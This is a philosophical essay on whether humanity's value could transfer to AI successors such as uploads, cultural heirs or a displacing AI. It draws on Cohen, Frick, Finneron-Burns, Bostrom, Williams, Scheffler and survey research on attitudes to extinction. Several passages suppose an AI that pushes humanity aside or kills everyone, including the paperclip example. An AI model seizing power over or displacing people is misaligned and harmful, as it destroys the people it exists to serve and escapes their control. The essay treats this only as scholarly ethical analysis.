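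Pugh and colleagues turn these remarks into an objection to human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve people beyond good health. The objection is that human nature is valuable, so people have reason to preserve it as it is, even if a different nature would be better. They think this has an advantage over religious or "natural order" objections, because a conservative need not explain why blind evolution produced the best possible creature. If we had evolved differently, a conservative would have had reason to preserve that nature instead.

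They also notice a difficulty with applying the view to a whole species. Particular people exist now, but future people do not, and humanity in the abstract may not be the sort of thing that one can preserve. Taken strictly, Cohen's conservatism might favour extending the lives of people alive today over having any new generations, which is nearly the opposite of what Frick wants. Frick can avoid this only if people can cherish humanity itself, and not just each human being.

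Pugh and colleagues conclude that the objection to enhancement is weak except against sudden or radical changes. All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's examples, has acquired plumbing and electricity without ceasing to be what it is, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would spoil it. They call acceptable changes "organic". Human beings have also become less violent over the centuries and scored better on intelligence tests, and few people regret these changes. Some enhancements even preserve what is valuable. In their example, Edward takes a drug that gives him 30 more years without mental or physical decline, which a conservative who values human life should welcome.

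They also distinguish improving a thing from replacing it. A husband who takes a drug to control his pathological envy, in order to save his marriage, is not disloyal to his wife or to himself, but he would be if he left her for someone more charming. The distinction matters for AI successors because most enhancement changes people who go on living, while the AI of scenarios (c) and (d) would replace them. A conservative could therefore accept extensive changes to human beings and still object to AI successors that differed from us no more than the enhanced humans did.

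Uploads are harder to classify. Mogensen suggests that a conservative will define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people now, which would exclude radically alien descendants. He also imagines a future with billions of minds that began as scans of human brains and still have human psychologies and virtual human bodies, and he thinks many people would not regard it as human extinction in the usual sense. Judged by similarity, these uploads might be closer to humanity than the biological descendants in scenario (a). But Cohen was repelled by the man with the artificial brain parts, which suggests that he would not have accepted them.

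### Whether humanity is worthy of conservation

Cohen's bias applies only to things that are valuable on the whole. He did not think anyone should cherish an unjust institution just because it had some good features. Mogensen doubts that humanity meets this condition, because people are capable of profound evil and of indifference to it. He quotes Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because the species had lost its worthy status by doing such a thing. Mogensen takes Nozick to mean that humanity no longer merits the kind of concern people have for the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico.

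One reply is that a species does not commit crimes, and that particular people planned and carried out the Holocaust. Their victims and the people who hid them also belonged to humanity, and it would be perverse if the murderers' conduct lowered the worth of a species that includes them all. This reply works well if humanity is a lineage, since a lineage can't be guilty of anything. It works less well for Frick because his list includes sensitivity to moral reasons, and the Holocaust is evidence of how badly that sensitivity can fail.

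Frick could still say that a capacity can be valuable although people misuse it. A lion cannot commit an atrocity, because it can't recognise a moral reason and ignore it. Cohen's remark about the package supports this, though accepting envy as part of being human is very different from accepting genocide. And if a species can lose its standing through what its members do, presumably later members can recover it. The distinction between improvement and replacement also applies here, since people usually try to correct a serious fault in something valuable. An AI that killed off humanity, as the AI of scenario (d) might, would hardly be a worthier candidate by Nozick's standard.

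Mogensen's other objection is that if existing species have the particular value that Cohen describes, a conservative must also count the species that humanity destroys. Mogensen cites research which found that over the past 500 years mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and that losses on a comparable scale could follow within as little as three centuries. New species will eventually evolve, but they do little to make up for these losses for a conservative, who cares about the species that already exist. Mogensen notes the irony that people fear superintelligent AI because it might have the same relation to them that they now have to the rest of the living world.

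The obvious reply to the objection that humanity destroys other species is that people could stop. A conservative has reason to want both humanity and the tiger to survive, and needs to choose only if they cannot live together. Ending humanity would also not bring back the species that people have already destroyed. But if the conflict were unavoidable, human survival might mean the loss of thousands of species, and humanity's value as one species among others would not be enough to justify that. Putting humanity first would require saying that its capacities make it worth more than other species. This is the defence that best protects humanity from the objection, but it also makes humanity's value easiest for AI to share, because AI could have those capacities too.

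Mogensen adds that conservatism can't justify preserving humanity if its future would contain more suffering than happiness overall, since so much suffering would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. This seems right if human lives were mostly miserable, but it is less clear if the suffering were that of farmed animals. Cohen's condition concerns the value of the thing itself, and harm to others is an effect of humanity. That harm might still outweigh humanity's final value and give a decisive reason against human survival, just as a dam's effects on a valley might justify demolishing it even if it is a fine building. But the harm wouldn't show that humanity had no final value.

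### What people say about extinction

Frick asks his readers to grant that humanity has final value, which makes people's reactions to human extinction relevant. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. This ranking leaves open whether the step from no deaths to 80 per cent is worse than the step from 80 per cent to 100. People who think the second step is worse regard extinction as "uniquely bad", since that step adds fewer deaths but ends humanity.

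The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that humanity would enjoy a very long and far better future if it survived. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 people in the United States. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcome with no catastrophe first and total loss last.

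| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People killed (standard version) | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras killed | 44 | 35 |
| People made sterile | 47 | 29 |
| People killed, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 |
| People killed, with a utopian future at stake | 77 | 67 |

More people thus found extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans. This does not show that they value the zebra species more than humanity. Let *D* be the badness of all the individual deaths in a total catastrophe, and *S* the further badness of losing the species and its future. The badness of killing 80 per cent is 0.8*D*. Killing the rest adds 0.2*D* + *S*, which is more than 0.8*D* only if *S* is more than 0.6*D*. Most people think that a human death is far worse than a zebra's, so *D* is much larger in the human case, and *S* must be much larger too for extinction to count as uniquely bad. Someone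 could therefore value humanity more than zebras as a species and still answer that extinction is uniquely bad only for zebras.

This fits the researchers' explanation that participants felt strongly for the human victims and so concentrated on the immediate deaths. The sterility version tests the same explanation by keeping the species human but removing the deaths. It roughly doubled the British percentage, but the increase in the American sample was smaller and could have been due to chance. The zebra result suggests that many people see the end of a species as a loss beyond the deaths of its members, although fewer than half thought this loss outweighed the death of most of the herd. The result also doesn't show whether people cared about the zebra's lineage, its place on the savannah, its stripes or something else.

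The utopian version had the largest effect, but it doesn't isolate humanity's final value, because participants read both that people would be much happier in the future and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who cared only about happiness could find extinction uniquely bad for the first reason, and someone who shared Frick's view could do so for the second. The same study included 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the standard version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Among 65 Oxford students who gave that ranking, 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, a higher share than in either sample of the general public.

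Later research has confirmed that most people think human extinction would be bad, without repeating the comparison with zebras. In the 2019 study, 78 per cent of an American sample said so. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found somewhat lower figures of 69 and 66 per cent in two American samples and 70 per cent in a Chinese one. Between 21 and 27 per cent in each sample said that extinction would be neither good nor bad, which is more indifference than Rolston allowed for when he wrote that all ethicists think *Homo sapiens* ought to exist. (Most of these participants were presumably not ethicists.)

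Participants tended to think that extinction would be bad even if no one suffered, and worse if people did. This fits Frick's view, but it also fits the view that extinction is bad because it prevents future happy lives. When asked why extinction would be bad, participants gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The cultural heirs in scenario (c) could do most to reduce the loss of progress, because they would continue the sciences and arts that people had begun.

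## What has to survive for humanity to survive

If machines carried on the sciences and arts after the last person died, some people would say humanity had ended and others that it had taken a new form. They could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree, because "humanity" can mean a biological species, a set of capacities such as reasoning and making art, a history that each generation inherits and adds to, or some combination of these.

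The choice of definition settles much of the question of whether humanity's value could transfer to machines. Defining humanity as the species excludes the machines, however much they have learned from people, while defining it as the capacities includes them as fully as people. But a definition can't make anything valuable, and someone who defines humanity as the species may still think the species matters only for what its members can do. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers often build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definitions of it. She doesn't think this is necessarily a mistake, and her own definition does the same.

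### Cases in which people survive

The Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as all living human beings taken together. On that definition, humanity dies out when the last human dies. Frick and Finneron-Burns describe cases that test this definition. People survive in every case in the table except the last.

| Case | Human bodies | Capacities | Continuing history | Good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
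| Generations that never meet | Yes | Mostly | No | Possibly |
| Last Man Standing | A few | Yes, but with little use for them | Barely | Possibly |
| Stupid Virus | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uploads or conscious AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Frick imagines human beings who live in separate generations, each starting from scratch and not knowing that an earlier one existed. He thinks the species would survive but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity'" would not. This could happen if machines raised each generation and hid every trace of the earlier ones. Each generation could have most of the capacities on Frick's list, and the biological line would be unbroken, so neither missing capacities nor a broken lineage explains the loss. The loss occurs because nobody can take up anything that earlier people began. Frick's list does include a sense of history,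 which these people may lack, but they could gain one by inventing a false history and believing it, and that would not restore what they had lost.

Scenario (c), in which AI carries on human culture, is the reverse of Frick's case, because the biological line ends and the tradition continues. Anyone who thinks Frick's generations have lost something important should accept that cultural heirs would keep something important. This doesn't show that the tradition is enough by itself, because a tradition might matter only when it belongs to people.

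In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more welfare, so this one is slightly better than extinction if the survivors' lives are good. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was. She doubts that anyone who works to prevent extinction would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. She concludes that humanity is over in this case, although human beings are not extinct.

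One could also say that humanity still exists but has almost no prospects. A language with two remaining speakers still exists, even though it is dying. If the couple came across a thousand survivors in a bunker, nobody would say that humanity had come back into existence. Still, the case shows that people who want humanity to survive want more than for someone to be alive. It doesn't settle whether what is missing belongs to humanity itself or to its future.

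Finneron-Burns also points out that nobody can say how many people it takes to make up humanity, just as nobody can say how many trees make a forest. She contrasts a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die, with the Great Sphinx, which can last without anyone building more sphinxes. Her comparison can be extended to AI successors. If foresters replaced every dying oak with a birch, the place would still be a forest, and perhaps the same forest, but it would no longer be an oak wood. People who disagree about AI successors may likewise disagree about whether they value the larger whole that continues or the human beings who now make it up.

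The Stupid Virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. Its victims still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. The grazing descendants in scenario (a) reach the same condition much more slowly. Finneron-Burns thinks that if we hesitate to say humanity has survived the virus, we must think humanity includes some of what people can do. She connects this with Derek Parfit's description of people who care less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Such people should think the virus no better than extinction, since both end all three.

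This case supports the capacity view better than the others do, but a definition based on capacities has to apply to the group rather than to each member. Newborn babies and some people with severe brain injuries can't reason, yet they belong to humanity. The virus's victims would also remain somebody's parents and children, and any doctor who had escaped infection would look for a cure. Humanity would have lost most of what makes it special, but it would be strange to tell the doctor that there was no humanity left to save.

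In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a worldwide tyranny. Finneron-Burns suspects most people would not think humanity had survived. This is her least convincing verdict. If the tyranny fell after 50 years, people would say humanity was free again, not that one humanity had died and another had begun. She herself notes that flourishing might be either part of what humanity is or part of what makes humanity valuable, and the second fits this case much better. It also fits Frick's statement that we have reason to ensure humanity survives "in a flourishing state", a qualification that would be odd if humanity could not survive in any other state.

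### Humanity as a set of capacities

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who study existential risk (threats to humanity's whole future), both define "humanity" broadly enough to include beings that aren't biologically human. In 2013, Bostrom defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value", and he thought that changing into something else might be very desirable, depending on what we became. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings that we know of who respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he wants the word "humanity" to include them.

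Both definitions depend on origin as well as capacities. Bostrom's requires an origin on Earth, and Ord's requires any new agents to come from us. The difference matters, according to the post quoting Ord, because an intelligent species that evolved from some other animal after people died out would be intelligent life from Earth but not our descendant. Bostrom himself has written that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The humanoids of Arcturus V have every capacity that people have, but they fail both tests.

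If capacities are what matter, these conditions need a justification. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers one that doesn't depend on ancestry. She thinks humans are special for their intelligence and their high degree of sentience, the capacity to feel things as good or bad. If something else with both properties, such as AI, replaced us, she says this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. An alien civilisation elsewhere is different because it would exist whether or not life from Earth died out, so it doesn't reduce the value that extinction would destroy. This answers the worry that news of the Arcturans should make human extinction less troubling, at least for someone who thinks of value as an amount that can be lost. It doesn't help Frick as easily, because he cares about a kind continuing to have instances, and the Arcturans would be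 instances.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also differ from Frick's view in that one can accept them for studying risk without thinking that humanity has any final value. Ord values humanity largely for what it can bring about, because without beings who respond to moral reasons, nothing would push the world towards what is best or just. Greaves says that, more fundamentally, she wants the long future to contain large numbers of beings with high welfare. She adds that even AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without catastrophe if it went on to create many such beings. On that reasoning, humanity's capacities have instrumental value as a source of good outcomes. Frick's claim that the capacities ground final value needs separate support.

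Broad definitions also do little to specify what successors would care about. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, asks which values future kinds of "humanity" would share and objects that Bostrom's universal notion neglects the lives people are actually living. The objection seems to concern priorities rather than meaning, since someone could adopt the broad definition and still put living people first. The question about values is harder to answer. The AI of scenario (d) is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on Bostrom's definition of humanity its takeover would not itself be humanity's extinction. He can still call the takeover a catastrophe, because his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic loss of "potential for desirable future development", but he would have to show that the AI's future was undesirable.

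### Uploads and human bodies

Finneron-Burns's last case removes human bodies and keeps everything else. People upload their minds to machines, preserving their memories, skills, values and consciousness, or else AI becomes conscious without copying anyone. These machines make discoveries, enjoy a culture and have emotions. They don't get diseases, and they feel no physical pain because they have no nerves. If humanity consisted only of capacities, culture and flourishing, it would continue in these machines and might do better. Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that we should arrange to be replaced by artificial minds with better lives.

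Finneron-Burns rejects this and defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity ends in both cases, because the survivors of the virus cannot reason and the machines, which can, do not have human bodies. Her definition is less clear about Frick's generations, who have human bodies, can reason and might live well. They count as humanity unless "culture" means a culture handed down from the past.

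She accepts that anyone who holds this view has to explain why bodies matter apart from what people do with them. Her explanation draws on Bernard Williams, who thought that humans can matter specially to one another without mattering specially to the universe. She says it would make no difference from a cosmic point of view whether humans or robots had these capacities, but it might matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She also defends the definition as reflecting what many people consider valuable about humanity.

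That shows that many people care about human bodies, and perhaps that they are entitled to, but not that a world without human bodies would lack something valuable for its own sake. Handfield's *A good exit* similarly argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial and arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A partial reason can be a very good one, such as a parent's reason to rescue her own child first, but only particular people have it, and an impartial judge comparing the two worlds would not.

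Kinship also isn't closely tied to having a human body. The Arcturans have bodies exactly like ours but aren't related to us. An upload of your sister has no human body, but she remembers your childhood and may still call you on your birthday. Many people would feel more kinship with the upload than with the Arcturans, which counts in the upload's favor if kinship is what matters.

A better defence might start from how much of human life is bodily. People eat together, dance, nurse their children, get tired and grow old, and much of their art is about these things. Minds that had never done any of them might produce a culture that was impressive but not recognisably human. This is a good reason to care about a way of life shaped by bodies, though such a life doesn't require flesh. Mogensen's uploads, who keep virtual bodies much like ours, could carry on much of it. AI that had never had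 a body of any kind would have more trouble doing so.

Finneron-Burns also concludes that it would be "no better" for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her definition supports saying that humanity is extinct either way, but two extinctions can differ in value. A fire that destroys a museum and spares the library is better than one that destroys both, and a world of conscious machines with good lives seems better than an empty one even if none of them is human. Her definition would rule out transferring humanity's value to the machines, but not the possibility that the value of their lives could make up for its loss.

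### Terminal, final and normative extinction

People who define humanity differently can appear to agree when they say that they oppose human extinction. The philosopher Émile Torres has proposed a vocabulary that makes the disagreement visible. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
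- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** *Homo sapiens* leaves successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have.

All four successor scenarios involve terminal extinction, and none involves final extinction. They differ only in whether normative extinction has occurred.

| Scenario | Normative extinction? |
|---|---|
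| (a) New species | Yes if the descendants only graze and successors ought to reason; no if they keep what matters |
| (b) Uploads | No, unless they have no experiences or successors ought to have living human bodies |
| (c) Cultural heirs | As for uploads, and also yes if successors ought to descend from people |
| (d) Displacement | No if intelligence and experience are enough; yes if successors ought to share or continue what people cared about |

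Torres's example of normative extinction is an AI that kills everyone to turn the world's matter into paperclips. Such an AI is a successor, since it comes after us, but almost nobody would consider it a worthy one. The table shows that the term "normative extinction" doesn't settle disputes about value. Finneron-Burns could count uploads as a case of normative extinction because they lack human bodies, and Bostrom could disagree.

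Torres uses the distinction to criticise an influential group in and around the technology industry who warn of human extinction but, Torres argues, would not ultimately mind the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors followed. The definitions by Bostrom and Ord lend this some support, since neither treats the loss of the species as a disaster in itself. But Torres goes too far in suggesting that, on such a view, if AI massacred humanity, the great tragedy would be the lack of successors rather than the end of our species. Someone who is indifferent to the species can still be horrified by the killing of eight billion people. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process with its deaths and suffering, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. The painless extinction case is about Being Extinct.

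### Changes that people could endorse

Mogensen describes a position between caring about similarity to present people and caring only about capacities. On this view, it doesn't matter how alien our successors are, provided they became alien "for the right reasons". They are part of humanity's future if the changes leading from us to them, especially changes in values, could be endorsed on reflection (the "ratifiability of the transitions").

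On this view, our present values are probably badly wrong in some ways but are still the best place to start. People can notice their mistakes and correct them, as they did when they came to condemn slavery. The alternatives are to leave the future to nature, which is indifferent, or to whatever values some other species happens to have. A person who gives up a prejudice after hearing a good argument has changed for the right reasons, unlike someone brainwashed into the same opinion.

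This position distinguishes scenarios that the other definitions treat alike. It excludes the AI of scenario (d), however intelligent it is, because nobody had good reason to endorse being pushed aside. It could include uploads if people understood uploading and chose it freely, and exclude them if a government forced it on everyone. Cultural heirs would belong to humanity if their values grew out of human ones through reflection, but perhaps not if those values came from an unnoticed accident of training. Under this position, it also matters why the last people in the painless extinction had no children. They may have decided after long thought to hand over to the machines, or a chemical in the water may have made them sterile.

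It is hard to say whose endorsement counts. If it is ours, with our present values, we would limit the future to what we can already approve of. Most Europeans in 1500 would not have approved of religious freedom. If each generation only has to endorse the next step, a long series of small changes could lead almost anywhere, because every change also alters the people who judge the next one. The most promising standard is what we would endorse if we were better informed and thought more clearly, but nobody knows what that would be, and persuasive successors could easily convince us that we would endorse them.

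It is also unclear whether endorsement is valuable in itself or only a sign that things are likely to go well. Suppose the AI of scenario (d) happened, by luck, to have better values than any that people would have reached. If endorsement is only a sign, its absence no longer matters once we know how things went. Someone who still thinks that humanity's value was lost must think that how the change came about matters for its own sake. That would make the value partly historical, like the value of Lincoln's pen, but the history would be one of reasons and choices rather than ancestry, and AI could have a history of that kind.

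### Whether the capacities require consciousness

Some of the capacities on Frick's list can be described by what a being does. A machine that proves theorems and explains the proofs is reasoning in at least one legitimate sense, whether or not it feels anything. Appreciating music or pictures, by contrast, requires conscious experience. Sensitivity to moral reasons is harder to classify. A machine could reliably avoid cruelty without feeling anything, but some people will doubt that it could understand what is wrong with pain without having felt any.

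Torres describes a world exactly like ours, except that the people who play music, write poetry and cheer for their teams have no experiences at all. Philosophers call such beings "zombies". Many people think a world of zombies would have no value. On that view, a handover to machines without experiences would be no better than leaving nothing behind.

The claim that a civilisation of zombies would have no value is stronger than it needs to be. Mogensen reports that many philosophers think a being matters morally in its own right only if it is sentient. Others think consciousness without good or bad feelings may be enough, and some think preferences may be enough even without consciousness. Anyone who thinks a plant such as the tidal shore beggar's-tick has final value already believes that something can have it without feeling anything, and should hesitate to call a zombie civilisation worthless.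 It might have the kind of value that an intricate and very old thing has. But it would keep little of the value Frick describes, since nobody in it would enjoy a song or be moved by an argument for justice. If humanity's value rests on those capacities, most of it transfers only to successors with experiences.

Consciousness might also give human bodies the importance Finneron-Burns wanted for them. If only living bodies could be conscious, replacing them with computers would destroy what matters most, and uploading a person would kill them. But bodies would then matter only because experience depends on them, so an engineered animal with a good enough brain would serve equally well.

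Researchers have not settled whether AI is or could be conscious. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that the evidence has made it untenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. In May 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026). The philosopher Thomas Nagel has dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots (Sandle, *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, 2026). Anthropic is introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models (Sandle, 2026). In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) finds it dubious to claim either that AI is obviously not conscious or that it probably already is, and suspects that both claims are shorthand for moral attitudes.

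Greater AI capability alone is unlikely to end the disagreement, since a zombie civilisation would by definition behave exactly as a conscious one does. People deciding whether to hand over to cultural heirs could watch them compose, argue and grieve for years and still not know whether they were looking at scenario (c) or Torres's zombies.

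## Reasons from kinship and from the past

Someone could be sure that the cultural heirs of scenario (c) were conscious and had every capacity on Frick's list, and still want people to go on having children. That person need not be mistaken about the heirs' value. A woman who keeps her grandfather's wobbly kitchen table has a reason to keep it that her neighbour lacks, though the neighbour hasn't overlooked anything about the table.

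Her reason is *partial* because it depends on her own tie to the table. If the Mona Lisa has final value, anyone who could save it from a fire has some *impartial* reason to do so, even if they have never heard of Leonardo. Frick's argument, if it works, gives an impartial reason for humanity to survive.

Cohen's conservatism has room for both, since anyone at all can value the *David* as a particular thing, while *personal valuing* depends on the valuer's own relation to a thing. Although Bader notes that Cohen wrote mostly about particular valuing, personal valuing may be the more natural attitude to humanity, since people usually think of humanity as "us". It doesn't require anyone to show that humanity is better than its replacement, just as the woman need not think hers is a good table. But like other partial reasons, it explains only what people have reason to want while they are alive,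 which can include what happens after they die. (The woman may want her daughter to have the table.)

### Williams on loyalty to humans

Finneron-Burns took her distinction between mattering to us and mattering to the universe from Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. People who hear that a human being is trapped in a fire will send all the help they can for that reason alone. Critics suppose that these people must think humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms. Williams replied that they need not think this, because there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant.

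*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains how Williams turned this argument against philosophers who value capacities such as reasoning and language rather than species membership. If they say that these capacities matter to people, Williams can answer that being human does too. If they say it is simply better for the world to contain reasoning beings, he accuses them of imagining that our talents are "being cheered on by the universe". By this argument, the claim that a rational AI has what made humanity valuable is no better founded than the claim that only humans have it.

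That goes too far, because a judgement made from a human point of view need not be about humans. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that a person who values human life for its complex culture has a reason that would also apply to an animal with culture, while a person who values human life because it is human does not. One can likewise think that pain is bad wherever it occurs without supposing that it matters to the universe.

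Williams's thought experiment about aliens is more persuasive. Visitors wiser and better than we are arrive and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us, or painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams suspected that philosophers who value only capacities would collaborate with the visitors. He thought other people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might resist a larger one that wanted to absorb it.

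If we replace the aliens with AI, this becomes scenario (d) with an AI that is morally better than its victims. Williams seems right that people could refuse to make way for it without first proving that they were more valuable. But a nation can resist absorption simply because its language is its own to keep, without claiming that the world would be worse if the language disappeared.

### The charge of speciesism

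The philosopher Peter Singer borrowed the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder and made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined it as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He compared it to racism and sexism. If a conscious AI had the same interest in avoiding pain as a person, then by his principle it would be wrong to give the AI's pain less weight merely because it was not human.

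Williams thought the comparison failed because people justify these attitudes differently. Racists and sexists who try to justify themselves usually invent excuses, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans mostly offer no further reason, because "it's a human being" is already a basic reason for them. Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is accidental, since a racist could treat race as basic too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work and never claimed that the difference cleared humanism of prejudice. That is a fair defence of Williams, but Savulescu's point still stands, because a racist who stopped making excuses would be no less racist. Williams therefore still needs to say which group loyalties are acceptable and why, a criticism also made in the course notes.

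He did mention another difference, which Grau thinks Savulescu ignores. Oppressed groups of people come of age when they speak for themselves, whereas "other animals will never come of age". People will always have to decide how to treat animals without hearing their case. This difference may help justify partiality toward humans over animals, but it does little to justify partiality over AI, which could argue for its own interests at least as well as we argue for ours.

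Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally and whose judgement could overrule our loyalties. He thought that anyone who took on so much suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that this objection applies only to an observer who cares about reducing suffering and ignores happiness. Grau doubts that happiness would much console someone in such torment. He may be right about the psychology, but a person can weigh others' interests fairly without feeling everything they feel, as judges try to do.

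Savulescu's other main objection is that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to genes or the ability to interbreed. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon. We would probably not be much bothered. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the biologists' concept of a species is not the one that matters. He thinks people are loyal to humanity in the everyday sense, meaning the kind of creature we are, and that the silicon half would belong to it.

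Grau's reply shows that loyalty need not be arbitrary, but it also makes it easier for artificial beings to qualify as human. The silicon people have been our neighbours and colleagues all along, and uploads could be in nearly the same position. An AI that had never lived among people would have a weaker claim because of the life it had led, not because of what it was made of. Grau also allows that a non-human could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. Someone could therefore prefer grandchildren to machines out of loyalty and still have strong moral obligations to the machines.

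### Scheffler on attachment

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler gave two kinds of reasons for wanting humanity to continue. *Attachment-based* reasons depend on what people already love and value, while *attachment-independent* reasons come from the value of humanity itself. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) quotes Scheffler's description of attachment-independent reasons as reasons to try to extend "the chain of human generations" indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish.

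*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) explains that Scheffler thinks people are attached to a form of life with a certain culture and history, rather than to a biological species. In an earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argued that many ordinary activities have value for us only because we expect people after us to value similar things. If we learned that humanity was about to end, much of what we do would seem to lose its point.

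AI successors could restore the point of some activities and not others. A mathematician might be content to know that machines would read her proofs and build on them. A doctor working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease would get little comfort from such successors, because nobody would be left who could have the disease. For a couple restoring an old dance hall, it would depend on whether the machines danced. Knutzen observes that Scheffler's account favours preserving what people value over changing it, so successors would have to keep much of the human way of life to satisfy our attachments.

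Scheffler's attachment-independent reasons are about human generations, which seems to exclude AI. But Fanciullo mentions the existence of beings who value things as one of the goods that might make humanity's future worth having. If that is the relevant good, conscious machines that valued things would provide it, and Scheffler would need a further argument for limiting these reasons to human generations.

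### Why reasons differ between generations

The partial reasons that Handfield describes are strongest for the last few generations, whose projects extinction would cut short. If everyone gave up philosophy next century, for example, it would do more damage to the projects of a philosopher working now than to Plato's. Handfield expresses the idea in a simple model. The wellbeing of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

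*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

Here *p*ᵢ stands for the private goods that a generation produces and enjoys by itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) stands for the shared goods it gains when later generations continue its projects. Suppose the tenth generation has private goods worth 70. Its wellbeing is 70 if it is the last generation, but could be 100 if an eleventh generation continues its projects and so gives it shared goods worth 30.

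Some generation has to suffer this loss, which might seem to support Lenman's view that the timing of extinction doesn't matter impersonally. Handfield replies that postponement benefits the people who would have been last without making the new last generation worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. He adds that any benevolent outsider would also want people's projects to flourish, so the reason is not purely partial, though it has special force for the people who have those projects.

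Partial and impartial reasons can also conflict in the model. If the eleventh generation would live in agony, with private goods of −200, the tenth would still gain 30 by creating it, although it would be better overall if the eleventh never existed. Handfield thinks humanity is almost certain to face this choice if it lasts long enough, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable and the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

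Handfield sets aside non-human heirs, but he says in a footnote that shared goods require cultural continuity, not membership of the same species. Distant aliens who happened to make the same discoveries would add nothing to our lives because they would have no connection with us, whereas AI that continued human culture would have one. The tenth generation could then have no children and still receive some or all of its 30 units from the machines, depending on how closely their culture was related to its own. This would also remove much of the temptation to create miserable people for the sake of unfinished work.

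Handfield thinks our descendants might also make our own lives worse by committing vicious injustices, or by destroying great works of art and replacing them with kitsch. The AI in scenario (d) could do both. But he suspects that a generation with such hateful practices might not count as our cultural descendants, in which case our culture would already have died out.

### Whether humanity owes the past a future

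In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue that even if everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out, this would wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. In their main example, Michael shortens his own life by ten years to give part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would think Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting such a gift, although Michael had no duty to give it. Kaczmarek and Beard think people now would similarly waste the sacrifices of the past if they let humanity end.

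Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that ignoring a benefactor's hopes betrays any trust, because trust requires an agreement. For example, she thinks that if she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, and they spent it on a new kitchen, they would not have betrayed her trust. Her other main objection is that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence.

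Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray a trust, though they may be justified in doing so, and that how worthwhile a sacrifice is can be a matter of degree. They appeal to gratitude in support of their view that people can benefit from being created. People born since the Cold War are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm and helped avert a nuclear war, even though many of them would never have existed if the war had happened.

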